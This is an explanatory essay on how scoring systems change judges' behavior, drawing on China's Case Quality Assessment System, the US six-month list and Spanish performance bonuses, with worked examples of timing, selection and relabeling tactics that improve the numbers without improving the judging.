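# How judges, workers and AI models change their behavior when a metric or an AI system scores them

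## How Chinese courts came to score their judges

A metric is a number that someone uses to judge how well a person, an organization or a model is doing. Employers tie pay to metrics, governments rank schools and hospitals by them, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use them to train and compare models. Social scientists have written since at least the 1970s that people tend to change their behavior to improve the number, and not always in ways that whoever chose it wants. China's courts are an unusually well documented case. Between 2008 and 2014, the Supreme People's Court (SPC), which is China's highest court and also administers the lower courts, scored courts across the country on 31 statistics. Researchers spoke to judges and read internal papers from those years.

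Chinese courts still use such numbers to set judges' bonuses. In December 2018, the Shandong High People's Court issued a formula for its judges' quarterly bonuses (山东省高级人民法院, 2018). A judge earns points for each finished case: 1 for an ordinary civil appeal and 1.3 for a civil case that the court hears as a first trial. If the Supreme People's Court sends a first-trial case back for a new trial, the judge loses a tenth of the points, and if it changes the result, the judge loses a fifth, which leaves 1.04. Neither penalty applies if the reason was new evidence. A case that took more than eighteen months earns half its points, and one that took more than three years earns none. The court also expects about 6 points' worth of finished cases a month, so a judge with only 4.5 loses another quarter of a point. Each quarter, the court sets the value of a point based on the total its judges have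 scored, and pays them accordingly.

Courts have also begun to check decisions with AI. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes systems that compare a judge's draft with similar past cases and send a warning when the draft departs from them. The judge must then justify the departure to the court's leaders. Is the behavior of Chinese judges under the older statistics a sound basis for predicting what people do when an AI system scores them?

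### The courts and the people who run them

China has four levels of ordinary court. Most cases start in basic courts, which sit in counties and city districts. Above them are the intermediate courts, then a high court in each province, then the SPC. Each level supervises the judicial work of the level below, and the judgment of the second court to hear a case is final, so a losing party gets one appeal, according to *Judicial Reform of Chinese Courts (2013-2018)* (2019). The appeal court can uphold the judgment, change it, or send it back to the first court for retrial (remand). The reversal rate is the share of a court's or judge's decisions that a higher court changes or remands. A party may also apply to have a case reopened for error after a final judgment.

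The law also gives a court six months to finish an ordinary civil case at first instance. Certain periods, such as the wait for a medical report in an injury claim, can be left out of the six months, and a judge can ask the court's leaders for an extension.

Many cases end without a judgment. In court mediation, the judge brings the parties to an agreement, which the court then records. In a withdrawal, the plaintiff drops the suit, sometimes after a private settlement and sometimes under pressure from the judge. Both outcomes attract judges for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the case. Chan (2016) points out in *An Uphill Battle* that nobody can appeal a mediated settlement. Chan also explains that the SPC regarded settlement as a success in its own right because its leaders held judges to the principle of *anjie shiliao*, meaning that the case is closed and the dispute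 is truly over. By that standard, a dispute is not over if the losing party goes on to petition the government.

A Chinese judge works under the court's president, its vice presidents, and the heads of the divisions that handle civil, criminal or other cases. Xin He, in *Pressures on Chinese Judges under Xi* (2021), reports from interviews that before the reforms that began in 2014, judges could rise only by winning an administrative post such as deputy division head, and that competition was fierce. The leaders also control the appraisal. By law, each court has a commission, chaired by the president, that assesses its judges, and the results affect their rewards, punishments, grade and salary. Chan writes that a reversal can hurt a judge's chances of promotion even when the commission finds that the judge did nothing wrong, because it still leaves a mark on the judge's record.

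### Why the SPC wanted numbers

The SPC faced what economists would call a principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent, cannot see most of what the agent does, and cannot be sure that the agent shares its goals. The SPC oversaw more than 3,000 courts and left a great deal to them, because it expected local judges to keep the peace as well as apply the law, and to know when a dispute needed something other than a ruling. From Beijing, it could not easily tell whether a judge was using that freedom well or using it to favor a friend.

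The Supreme People's Court (SPC) could not rely much on local court presidents to catch biased judges, the way organizations usually rely on local managers to watch their staff. Local governments controlled the courts' budgets and personnel, so the presidents depended on the same officials who might have wanted the bias. The SPC also could not rely much on professional reputation, peer review or criticism from legal scholars, which were all less developed in China than in countries with an older and more independent bar. Statistics offered a possible way to monitor judges without depending on the presidents.

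Kinkel (2022), in *The Judicial Cadre Evaluation System*, calls this "intra-state legibility", an idea Kinkel developed earlier with the political scientist William Hurst. Legibility is the anthropologist James Scott's word for what a state gains when it gives people fixed surnames or maps their fields on a standard grid. Distant officials can then understand a society that only locals understood before. Intra-state legibility applies the same technique to the state's own offices, so that the central government can understand them. A statistic such as the reversal rate is useful to officials in the capital because it leaves out nearly everything particular to a county court's work.

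The SPC relied on records kept by the same courts it wanted to monitor. Asking them for figures about work it could not observe only partly solved its problem, because it then had to trust the courts to report accurately.

Local courts experimented with scores before the SPC built a national scheme. China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019), an explainer by two writers on Chinese law, dates the appraisal of judges to the late 1990s. In January 2004, a court in Xintai, Shandong, began asking judges to pay part of their salaries into an account. The court added or deducted money based on their performance, and judges received the balance when they retired. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a United States government body, described the plan in CECC's *Local Chinese Court Implements Financial "Self-Discipline" Measures to Encourage Judicial Performance* (2004). It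 warned that judges with a target for reversals would consult the higher court before ruling or press the parties to settle, but it offered no data on what the Xintai judges did.

### Inside the Case Quality Assessment System

The national scheme was the Case Quality Assessment System (CQAS). The Supreme People's Court had promised a unified way to evaluate trial work in its reform program for 2004 to 2008. It piloted the CQAS in 2008, formally adopted it in March 2011, and ended it in the last days of 2014.

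The CQAS had 31 indices in three groups. China Justice Observer counts 11 under fairness, 10 under efficiency and 10 under impact (some translators prefer "effect" or "effectiveness"). Fairness meant mostly how often higher courts corrected a court's decisions. Efficiency meant speed and volume. Impact took in mediation, withdrawal, the enforcement of judgments, and how often parties accepted a ruling without appeal. The SPC combined the groups in fixed proportions:

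Total = 0.40 × fairness + 0.30 × efficiency + 0.30 × impact

Each group score was itself a weighted sum of its indices. The two heaviest indices in the fairness group measured corrections. One, weighted at 19 percent, covered first-instance judgments that a higher court changed or remanded for error. The other, weighted at 21 percent, covered judgments already in force that a court later corrected. These weights are shares of the fairness group's score, which made up 40 percent of the total. The table converts the main weights that Chan lists into shares of the whole score.

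| What the index measured | Group | Share of group | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-instance judgments changed or remanded for error | Fairness | 19% | 7.6% |
| Judgments in force later corrected | Fairness | 21% | 8.4% |
| Speed of handling cases (five indices) | Efficiency | 48% | 14.4% |
| Volume of cases finished | Efficiency | 34% | 10.2% |
| Mediation rate | Impact | 8% | 2.4% |
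| Withdrawal rate | Impact | 6% | 1.8% |
| Applications to reopen a final case | Impact | 10% | 3.0% |
| Judgments fully enforced | Impact | 15% | 4.5% |

(Chan places mediation and withdrawal under efficiency. China Justice Observer puts them in the third group, and their position in the SPC's numbering, 23 and 24 out of 31, agrees with that. The share of the total is the same either way.)

Speed and productivity made up about a quarter of a court's total score, more than the 16 percent for avoiding the two kinds of correction. These weights don't settle which mattered more to judges, because each correction index was a single number with a plain meaning, while speed was spread over several indices. Many provincial high courts also declared particular indices "hard targets" that lower courts had to meet whatever else they did. High and intermediate courts could adjust the weights too, though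 most stayed near the SPC's version. One rich coastal province gave mediation 12 percent and withdrawal 5 percent.

Courts everywhere track efficiency by the closure rate, the cases finished in a period as a share of the cases taken in. The SPC distrusted this measure because a court can raise it by taking in fewer cases, so it substituted the share of cases finished within the normal legal time limit. The new index counted an ordinary civil case still open after six months against the court, whether the judge was waiting for an expert's report or doing nothing. Many local courts kept using the closure rate as well.

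Chan found no measure in the CQAS of whether a ruling was well reasoned or useful to later courts. Its 31 indices included one for the quality of judgments, but court leaders gave it little attention, and those who used it tended to grade form. A draft rubric that the Shaanxi high court issued in 2010 described good judgments in general terms, such as clear facts and correct law, but set precise deductions for faults like more than six typing errors or a missing case type.

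A judge's results counted toward the division's score, and the divisions' results counted toward the court's. The SPC's documents provided for assessing courts, and each court scored individual judges under its internal rules, so the details varied from place to place. Pressure to score well passed from the court down to its divisions and judges. Kinkel spent nearly fifteen months in China between 2012 and 2014, mainly studying courts in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu, and concluded that court leaders' own careers depended on their courts' collective results. Those results depended on keeping experienced judges who could decide cases quickly and accurately, while law firms were offering the same people much better pay.

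The SPC judged a court's figures against the highest, lowest and average values in the country rather than a fixed standard, and some provincial high courts published league tables of the courts beneath them. One basic court had 102 decisions changed or remanded between October 2010 and the end of 2011. That was only 0.65 percent of its cases, but it ranked last in its city. Kinkel and Hurst reported that a basic court in Shenzhen had a ceiling of 12 percent in the same era. The gap is so wide that the two courts probably used different denominators, perhaps all decisions in one and only appealed decisions in the other. The city's ranking, though, used the same measure for every court. A court at the bottom could not know how much it needed to improve, because its neighbors were improving too.

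Judges' base salaries were low, especially compared with what lawyers earned in the big cities, and some grassroots judges could receive a performance bonus as large as their base salary. A judge who scored poorly on an important index could lose the bonus or be fined, and in serious cases could be transferred or demoted. Some courts also circulated the names of judges who had fallen behind.

### Proxies, stakes and reactivity

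The SPC cared about correct and fair decisions, which are hard to measure, so it used the reversal rate as a proxy. This rate measures how often an appeal court disagrees with the lower court. A careless judge will probably have more reversals than a careful one, but the rate is an imperfect measure of correctness because a party can accept a wrong judgment when an appeal costs too much, and an appeal court can itself be wrong. China Justice Observer notes that judges made a similar complaint about the appeal rate, since a party's unhappiness with a judgment doesn't prove that the judgment was bad.

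The bonus, the promotion and the public shaming are stakes, meaning consequences that depend on a score. For an AI model, the stakes are the training updates that a score produces. A proxy with no stakes may stay useful for years, but stakes give people a reason to work on the proxy directly.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, argued more broadly in 1976 that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will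 distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different problems in a court, though people often treat them as one. Suppose that judges start to settle doubtful cases so that nobody can appeal them. The reversal rate falls, and a low rate no longer separates good courts from cautious ones, as Goodhart's law predicts. Campbell's law also covers damage to the judging itself. The parties in those cases have lost the ruling they came for, and better statistics could not repair that.

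Social scientists call it reactivity when measuring something changes it. The SPC intended this effect in the CQAS, whose stated purpose was to improve judges and strengthen their sense of responsibility. The results are hard to judge because a falling reversal rate could mean either that judges had become more careful or that they had learned to keep cases away from the appeal court.

### One court's newsletters

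Telling those apart takes evidence from inside a court, and the richest comes from the basic court with the 0.65 percent reversal rate. A sociologist and a legal scholar who studied it called it Court J to protect their sources. It is a busy court in one of the wealthiest cities on the coast, and its district has many Taiwanese and other foreign companies, which bring slow and politically sensitive commercial cases. The researchers used personal connections to obtain the court's internal newsletters for 2012, the first full year after the CQAS formally launched.

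The court's trial management office, which tracks cases and reports to the president, wrote the newsletters in consultation with the leadership. Most basic and intermediate courts put out similar newsletters monthly, but Court J's came out weekly, and sometimes more often. They contain rankings, lists of overdue cases naming the judge responsible for each, new orders to the divisions, and fairly frank discussion of where the court was losing points and how it might regain them. The researchers also interviewed about ten judges from different parts of China after the CQAS had ended, and used official statistics and the existing literature.

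The newsletters are strong evidence of what the leaders knew, wanted and told their judges to do, because in them an office explained at the time how an index added up and which cases to handle differently as a result. They are weaker evidence of how the judges responded. The managers who wrote them were trying to get results and had every reason to make the laggards look idle. They recorded orders and totals far more often than what went on between a judge and the parties. When the number of overdue cases fell sharply before a deadline, the researchers had no data on how the judges had closed them.

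Court J also cannot represent all of China's some 3,000 courts. The researchers chose it partly because it was an extreme case, ranked near the bottom and led by people desperate to improve its position. A court in the middle of the rankings may have done much less. There is no matched court outside the CQAS to compare it with, so the newsletters are not enough to separate the effect of the scores from that of a rising caseload. They can show that a given response to the scores occurred and how it worked, but not how common it was.

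Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) held in-depth interviews with 51 trial and enforcement judges in north, central and southeast China, years after the CQAS ended, when courts still set their own targets. The judges described a constant shortage of time, which the researchers attributed to wide-ranging duties, heavy assessment targets and too few staff. The judges coped by working faster and for longer hours, and their work came to center on closing cases. The researchers see this as a potential threat to the quality of decisions, though interviews alone cannot show that decisions got worse.

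## Changing the count without changing the work

Closing a case adds one to a court's total however it is closed, but the method may matter a great deal to the people involved. Suppose a claim for an unpaid debt has been open for five months in a court that should finish such claims within six. The judge may put in more effort, track down the missing witness over a weekend and rule in time. The judge may instead shift the timing, ruling on this claim now and leaving another with a later deadline, so that the year's work stays the same. Selection happens earlier and changes which cases enter the count. The court might have told the creditor to come back in January, or taken in a hundred simple claims so that one slow one barely affected its figures. Relabeling records a real outcome under the category that scores best. A false record describes something that didn't happen, such as a mediation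 session that nobody held.

Gaming means raising a score without improving what it stands for, or while harming it. Working harder isn't gaming, but falsifying a record always is. Changes in timing, selection and labeling can be harmless or harmful, depending on what happens to the litigants. All five can move the same statistic in the same direction, so telling them apart requires court papers or data on individual rulings.

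### Which cases enter the count

A court can raise its closure rate without finishing more cases. Suppose a court takes in 1,000 cases in a year and finishes 900, for a rate of 90 percent. If it turns away 50 last-quarter claims that it couldn't finish by the end of December, its rate rises to 900 out of 950, or 94.7 percent. By the 2000s it was an open secret that people in many parts of China found it hard to file a lawsuit after October. Nobody seems to have counted the refusals, which would be difficult because a refused claim never gets a case number.

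The SPC knew about the practice and designed its index based on the six-month limit partly to stop it. A claim filed in December could not become overdue until June, so a court lost nothing by accepting it. When the CQAS ended, the SPC told courts to go back to the closure rate, which brought back the old reason for refusing late claims. It is less clear whether the refusals also came back. GMT8 Press' *China's Supreme Court corrected 1403 cases* (2025), a short news item, reports that the SPC corrected 1,403 wrongful refusals to file in the first half of 2025. It doesn't link them to the end of the year, and the only reason it discusses for the refusals is that people had not used a model form.

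A court can also improve its figures by taking in more easy cases. Sun Lin (2024), in *From Means to End*, studied a district court that had won honors for reforming the way it settled disputes, while its number of new civil and commercial cases rose and fell abruptly. Sun found that an important reason for these swings was that the court "injected" batches of similar claims over property-management and heating contracts and then "spun them dry" to meet its assessment targets. These claims took little time to hear and ended when the plaintiff withdrew them.

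Adding such cases improves several indices at once. If a court has finished 800 of its 1,000 ordinary cases and adds 500 quick fee claims, its closure rate rises from 80 to 86.7 percent. The average time per case falls and the withdrawal rate rises, while the people in the ordinary cases wait as long as before. Some of the fee claims may have been real disputes that the companies would have brought anyway, in which case the court was choosing which cases to accept and when. If nobody meant to pursue them, the filings were close to false records. Sun's evidence comes from one court, so it can't show how common the practice is.

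Gu Peidong, a law professor at Sichuan University, writes that some courts complain of having too many cases and too few judges, but also increase the number of cases by splitting up claims that they should or could have heard together. He calls this the pursuit of "judicial GDP". Even without splitting, what the parties consider one lawsuit can appear in the statistics as several cases, because each stage can have its own case number.

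Turning claims away and splitting them each improve a different metric. Turning away a claim that arrives in November keeps it from lowering the closure rate. Splitting one claim into two raises the number of cases finished per judge and, under a scheme like the Shandong high court's, could also raise the judge's bonus.

Individual judges had less control over which cases they received, though the mix mattered just as much to their scores. One evasive defendant could keep a case open for months past the limit. Judges constantly complained about the cases their division heads gave them, and kept complaining after many courts began assigning cases randomly by computer. Some told researchers studying Court J that they thought the program was rigged. They may have been wrong, but their suspicion suggests how much they thought depended on which cases they got.

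### Stopping the clock

Judges who were short of time learned to use the periods that the law leaves out of the six months, which they called stopping the clock. A judge could stop the clock while waiting for a medical report, when a party had died and the heirs had to step in, when a defendant had disappeared, when another government office had to agree to something, or when a settlement seemed close. Court leaders were reluctant to grant formal extensions, so judges more often gained time this way. Some did it to delay a ruling that they expected someone to appeal, and others did it to hide that they had done nothing.

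The SPC thought that judges were stopping the clock too casually, so its new index did not account for the reasons for a delay. In the spring of 2012, Court J's senior judges tested this suspicion by drawing a random sample of 200 cases that had run past the limit and checking why. In about 47 percent, the judge had a legitimate reason, such as waiting for forensic evidence, and had followed the required procedure. In another 47 percent, the judge had given a reason but skipped some of the steps. The remaining 6 percent or so had no good reason. The published account puts this last group at 15 cases in one place, but at 13 where it quotes the court's newsletter, and 13 fits the percentages better.

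By either figure, judges had offered at least a plausible reason for more than a dozen delays for every one that lacked a good reason. The audit isn't neutral evidence, because Court J's leaders disliked the index and would have been glad to show that most delays were justified. A missing form can also hide an invented reason. Still, the same newsletter harshly criticized the judges at fault, which would be odd in a document meant to excuse them.

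The newsletters come closest to describing false records in their complaints about those judges. Some forms cited mediation several times as the reason for stopping the clock, but the case files had no details of any mediation. The judges may have invented the talks, or may have held them by telephone and written nothing down. When the SPC ended the CQAS, it criticized a "reification of data" in the courts, which the researchers took as a hint that numbers had been doctored. There is little evidence of outright falsification, as one would expect, since people avoid leaving a record of it.

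Court J's leaders pressed judges to clear overdue cases without waiting for them to agree that the index was fair. Their newsletters printed the lists of overdue cases twelve times in the first half of 2012. In late March they ordered judges to report weekly on their unresolved cases and to set a target date for finishing every new one. The provincial high court wanted courts to clear 90 percent of their overdue cases by May 31, and Court J had 387. For mid-April, the newsletters reported only that the court was 51.24 percentage points short of that target, which works out to 150 cases closed.

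| Date in 2012 | Overdue cases closed | Still open | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 150 | 237 | 38.8% |
| About May 21 | 342 | 45 | 88.4% |
| May 31 | 367 | 20 | 94.8% |

Judges who had failed to finish these cases for months closed 217 of them in the last six weeks. The court announced the total but didn't record how the judges closed them. In other courts, the researchers had watched judges repeatedly visit stubborn litigants, ask officials they knew for help, and even pay litigants extra compensation from the court's own money. These methods take effort, and a litigant might be grateful for them. But a judge can also close a case quickly by pressuring the plaintiff to withdraw, or by ruling before the evidence is in.

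Of the 20 cases that stayed open, several involved Taiwanese or Korean defendants. In others, the court had to look for a missing defendant by public notice, wait for an audit, settle which court had jurisdiction or bring in new parties. A judge can't hurry most of these things. The judges seem to have closed nearly every case within their control, but they could have done so either by working harder or by cutting corners.

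The pressure on judges continued after the index ended. In many basic courts, a reminder now flashes on the judge's screen when a case runs past the time limit, and judges told the researchers that they can no longer pause the time limit when they need to. One judge in Beijing called the restored closure rate "just another set of numbers trying to do the same thing".

### Recording settlements as mediations

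Court J's newsletters also contain an unusually open instruction to relabel private settlements. Judges normally record these as withdrawals, but can record them as court mediations instead. A senior official pointed out that mediation carried a weight of 12 percent in the province and withdrawal only 5 percent, and urged judges to do their best to have parties who had settled privately finish with a court mediation.

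Suppose that a court has 100 settled cases, and that it persuades the parties in 10 of them to sign a court mediation where the plaintiff would otherwise have withdrawn. The mediation rate goes up by 10 points and the withdrawal rate goes down by 10, so the score changes by

0.12 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 points

The switch ends no extra disputes. This calculation assumes that the 100 settled cases are the court's whole caseload and that one point on either rate adds one point to the score before weighting. A real court also decides many cases by judgment, so its gain would be smaller. At the SPC's weights of 8 and 6 percent, the same switch would have earned only 0.2 points. By changing the two weights, the province more than tripled the reward for the switch, probably without meaning to.

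The switch has some real effect for the parties. A plaintiff can ask a court to enforce a mediation agreement as it would a judgment. A private settlement is only a contract, so if the debtor breaks it, the creditor may have to sue again. Some plaintiffs were probably better off with the mediation agreement, whatever the judge's motive. It is unknown how many judges went along with the request.

Some basic courts used a second method, which exploited how the mediation rate was calculated. Chinese courts hear straightforward cases under a simplified procedure, with one judge, and more complicated cases under the standard procedure, with a panel. The overall mediation rate combined the rates for the two procedures, giving more weight to the standard one. These courts therefore started most cases under the simplified procedure and moved a case to the standard procedure when it was about to settle.

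Suppose 30 of a court's 100 cases are hard enough to need a panel under the standard procedure, and 6 of those 30 settle. The mediation rate for the standard procedure is 20 percent. If the court instead starts all 100 cases under the simplified procedure and moves only the 15 that are about to settle to the standard procedure, that rate rises to 100 percent. The cases that don't settle stay in the simplified group, where they lower the court's score less. The court ends up assigning panels to cases that no longer need them and leaving the hard cases with a single judge.

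National figures can't show how much of this happened, because the courts had other reasons to mediate. Fan (2023), in *Beyond law and politics*, charts how first-instance civil cases ended between 1986 and 2020. The mediated share fell steadily while the courts were stressing formal law, rose after 2003, when national policy prioritized mediation, and fell again after 2014, when policy shifted back toward judgments. The CQAS rewarded mediation in the same years that the country's leaders were demanding it, and ended as they stopped.

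The SPC has since published a combined rate for mediation and withdrawal in civil cases. The simplest version of the trick, moving a settled case from one heading to the other, doesn't change this rate. The rate rose by 7.3 points in 2025 to 47.4 percent, according to Huanqiu's Chinese news report *最高法:2025年全国法院民事调解撤诉率47.4%*. A judge can still raise it by pressing people to settle or withdraw when they would rather have a ruling.

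### Deadlines and public shame in American courts

Court J's newsletters give totals, while studies of American courts track individual rulings by date. Federal trial judges in the United States have life tenure and salaries that nobody can cut, so a bad statistic does them little harm beyond embarrassment. Under the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, the courts' administrative office publishes a list of each judge's civil cases more than three years old and motions (requests for a ruling) that have waited more than six months. The list, which one judge called a "report of shame", comes out twice a year and covers cases and motions pending on March 31 and September 30.

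De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, used the complete record of federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017, which begins well before the list did. They found that judges close substantially more cases and decide more motions in the week just before each list. A review of their 2018 draft in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the three-year rule did not make cases close any sooner, probably because judges already finished most of them within three years. Closures still bunched in the list weeks, so for whole cases the list seems to have shifted the timing of closures and done little else.

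Motions were different, and their deadlines created a natural experiment. After a 30-day grace period, a judge who wanted to keep a motion filed on August 29, 2011 off the list had to decide it by the following March, about seven months after filing. For a motion filed on August 31, the judge had until the end of September 2012, about thirteen months. Lawyers who file two days apart are unlikely to bring very different motions, so any difference in waiting time probably comes from the deadline. The researchers hand-coded almost 800 motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. On average, judges decided motions with the earlier deadline ten to thirty days faster.

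Some motions took longer, which the average does not show. In the draft, when judges missed the deadline for the March list, they left about a fifth of the remaining motions until the last three weeks before the September list. A judge already on the March list gains nothing by deciding those motions in May instead of September.

The draft also found that appeal courts were 40 percent more likely to send back cases that judges had closed in a list week. Judges may have rushed these cases, or they may have put off the hardest ones until the deadline, and hard cases are more prone to error whenever they are decided. The published version calls the evidence on errors suggestive.

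*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing motions by when lawyers filed them, which the judge doesn't choose. The appendix to an earlier version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), uses summary judgment motions filed between 2005 and 2014, about 90,000 of them close to the cut-off dates. When judges had six more months before a motion could appear on the list, they took about 0.8 months longer to decide it, against an average of 5.4 months. They granted and denied motions at about the same rates either way. But appeal courts upheld more of the rulings made with the longer allowance, by roughly three to five percentage points in most versions of the test. That difference disappears in the narrowest comparison, which uses only motions filed within a week of the cut-off and has the smallest sample.

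Petkun's published paper estimates that judges resolve the most exposed matters about 14 percent faster than the least exposed. Later delays in the same cases offset part of that gain, and the time saved over all motions is only about 4 percent. In the earlier version, rulings on motions with the longest allowance began to pile up about 15 days before the deadline, and there were correspondingly fewer rulings until about 95 days after it. Some of the speed therefore came from judges making rulings in the last two weeks that they would otherwise have made over the next three months. The people waiting for those rulings did get them sooner, but the appeal figures suggest that some got worse ones.

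U.S. Courts still publishes the list. *CJRA Appendix A* (2026) counts 9,593 motions pending for more than six months on March 31, 2026, only slightly fewer than the 9,707 that U.S. Courts reported for September 30, 2024. Judges attach a code that gives a reason for each delay. The CQAS index had no way to record a reason, though Court J's audit suggests that most of that court's judges would have had one to give.

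### Spanish judges and the bonus line

The pattern of adjustment is even clearer in Spain, which tied judges' pay to their output. Contini, Mohr and Velicogna (2014) explain in *Formula over Function* that Spain's judicial council gave each type of proceeding a standard value in hours. In a civil court of first instance, a large claim was worth 12 points and a lesser claim 3.25, and judges were expected to total 1,320 points a year. From 2004, a judge who passed the expected total by more than 20 percent received a bonus of 5 percent of salary. A judge who heard only lesser claims had to finish 407 a year to meet the expected total and 488 to earn the bonus.

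In *Performance Pay and Judicial Production*, Bagues and Esteve-Volart (2017) found that average output rose and more judges passed the threshold. Contini and colleagues cite figures from a 2010 version of the same research, which compared the first half of 2003 with the second half of 2005. Output rose by 7 percent and the cost by 2 percent. But most of the additional judges above the 120 percent threshold were just above it, and the number producing more than 160 percent of the expected total fell by about a quarter.

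The most productive judges slowed down even though the bonus took nothing away from them. Bagues and Esteve-Volart suggest that it may have weakened their intrinsic motivation, meaning the wish to do the work for its own sake. A judge who took pride in an exceptional year may have felt differently once the council paid a bonus for reaching 120 percent and nothing for anything beyond it. Judges may also have delayed some cases. The council compared each judge's output with the benchmark every half-year, so a judge who was already well past 120 percent in June could save a few nearly finished cases for July, when they would count toward the next bonus. Half-year totals don't show whether judges had lost interest or were holding cases back.

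Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the scheme violated judges' financial independence. A revised version in 2008 kept the 5 percent bonus above 120 percent, added a 3 percent bonus for judges between 100 and 120 percent, and dropped the penalty for those below 80 percent. Fewer judges then finished just above 120 percent and more finished just above 100. This is stronger evidence than the 7 percent rise, because the cluster of judges shifted when the new bonus line was added. The 7 percent figure compares two dates between which other things may have changed. More judges also fell below 80 percent after the revision, so the penalty had apparently kept some of them above that line even though the council had never used it.

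None of these figures measures the quality of the decisions. Doménech Pascual (2008) argued in *The Pernicious Influence of Judicial Performance Incentives on Judges' Decisions* that some Spanish judges had gamed the scheme at the expense of due process, and that the scheme may have affected which way they ruled. The argument rests mainly on a theoretical model, with some supporting data, so it is better evidence that the incentive existed than of how many judges acted on it.

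### When a quicker closure helps

Reacting to a count can also help people. Those waiting for a ruling often can't move on with their lives or businesses, so a judge who finishes sooner because a list is due may be doing them a favor. Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025) reports SPC data showing that cases pending for more than a year fell by over a third in 2024, while courts took in slightly more cases than the year before. If the judges decided or settled those old cases properly, many thousands of people got an answer they had waited too long for. But the drop could also include cases that plaintiffs withdrew under pressure, and some of those plaintiffs may have filed again, which would turn an old case into a new one.

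In the draft, De Figueiredo and colleagues tried to weigh the money that a winning party gains from a ruling ten to forty days sooner (a wider range than in the published version) against the American list's administrative expense and the risk of error. They concluded that the list did more harm than good and that Congress should abolish it. Failing that, they proposed publishing other figures, such as each judge's average or median time to a decision. That would remove much of the reason to rush in the last week of March, since saving a day in January improves an average by the same amount, but it wouldn't stop a judge from rushing in general.

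The three-year rule, the 120 percent line and the six-month limit all reward getting to one side of a threshold, and the American and Spanish data show judges clustering there. Averages have no threshold, but they are still open to selection, because a batch of heating claims improves an average too. A creditor's wait runs from the first time they bring the claim to the courthouse until the money arrives, and the closure rate covers neither date. If a clerk sends the creditor away in November, or a judge persuades them to withdraw and file again, the official wait gets shorter even though the creditor actually waits longer.

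## Deciding so as not to be reversed

Deadlines and bonus thresholds mostly changed when and how judges closed their cases, which a judge can do alone. A judge's reversal rate also depends on a higher court, which decides which judgments stand. A penalty for reversals therefore gives judges a reason to find out what the appeal court will accept and rule that way, or to avoid giving a ruling that anyone can appeal.

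A court with a low reversal rate mostly agrees with the court above it. The rate is therefore an early measure of consistency, although it compares decisions with the opinions of a few higher-court judges rather than with an AI system's predictions.

Few reversals are good evidence of good judging if the appealed cases are a fair sample of the court's work and the appeal judges reach their own view of each case and are usually right. The American studies of the six-month list relied on similar reasoning when they used appeal results to check for rushed rulings. This was reasonable because a federal judge has little to lose from a reversal and so little reason to influence the result.

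Chinese judges had more to lose. Courts across the country adopted rules to punish judges for "incorrectly decided cases", with penalties that included fines and a negative note in the judge's career file, according to Xin He's *Black Hole of Responsibility* (2012). Some local rules equated the phrase with statistics such as the reversal rate and the appeal rate, although it suggests cases that a judge got wrong, according to a study of how court leaders supervise judges by Fan Chuanming (2024), a law scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Reforms after 2013 limited formal liability to deliberate violations of the law and to gross negligence that led to a wrong decision with serious consequences. The courts then added a milder category for "quality defects" and made other parts of judges' appraisals stricter.

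### Keeping doubtful cases away from the appeal court

The parties choose which cases to appeal, so appealed cases are not a random sample. A company that has lost a large sum has more reason to pay for an appeal than a person who has lost a small one. The higher court changed 73 of the 102 decisions that put Court J last in its city and sent the other 29 back for retrial. Of the 102 cases, 97 were civil, 4 were criminal and 1 was administrative. Court J hears many foreign commercial cases, which could have given it more reversals than the city's other courts even if its judges were just as careful.

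A different denominator alone could explain the gap between Court J and the Shenzhen court. If 102 corrections were 0.65 percent of Court J's cases, the court handled about 15,700 cases. If 850 of those, or about one in eighteen, were appealed, the 102 corrections would be 12 percent of appeals, which is the Shenzhen ceiling.

Scoring makes the sample less representative, because judges can press the parties to settle the riskiest cases. Suppose a court finishes 200 cases, of which 20 are close calls that the losing side would appeal, and the appeal court would reverse 6 of them. The reversal rate is 3 percent of all cases. If the judges get 10 typical close calls settled, the appeal court reverses only 3 and the rate drops to 1.5 percent, although no judgment has improved. Counting reversals as a share of appeals would resist this tactic better, because the rate would be 30 percent with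 or without the settlements. But judges could lower that figure too by getting the parties to settle the cases the judges felt least sure of.

It is hard to say how often judges settled cases for this reason, because a settlement made for other reasons would look the same in the file. Court J's newsletters, for example, urged mediation because it counted toward the score, and also in cases involving Taiwanese investors, which were politically delicate. Settling a close case is also not always an evasion, since a compromise may suit both sides when neither can be confident of winning.

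### Asking the higher court first

When a case won't settle, the judge can ask the appeal court for its view before ruling. In such a request for instructions, the lower court describes the case, the higher court gives its view, and the judge writes a judgment that follows it. Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, argued in 2009 that these requests were widespread because of the systems that evaluate and discipline judges, and Xin He agrees.

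The practice helps inexperienced judges, and the parties may get the higher court's answer without paying for an appeal. But it also removes the independent second opinion that makes a low reversal rate meaningful.

Suppose that a case has two possible outcomes, one of them right, and that the trial judge and the appeal court would each pick the right one 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

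0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of cases

Suppose a trial judge and an appeal court each decide correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of each other, in cases with two possible outcomes. They agree in 68 percent of cases, and the appeal court reverses the other 32 percent. When they agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time. If the trial judge instead always asks the appeal court first and follows its advice, the reversal rate falls to zero, but the judgments they agree on are right only 80 percent of the time, because both courts are now giving the appeal court's opinion.

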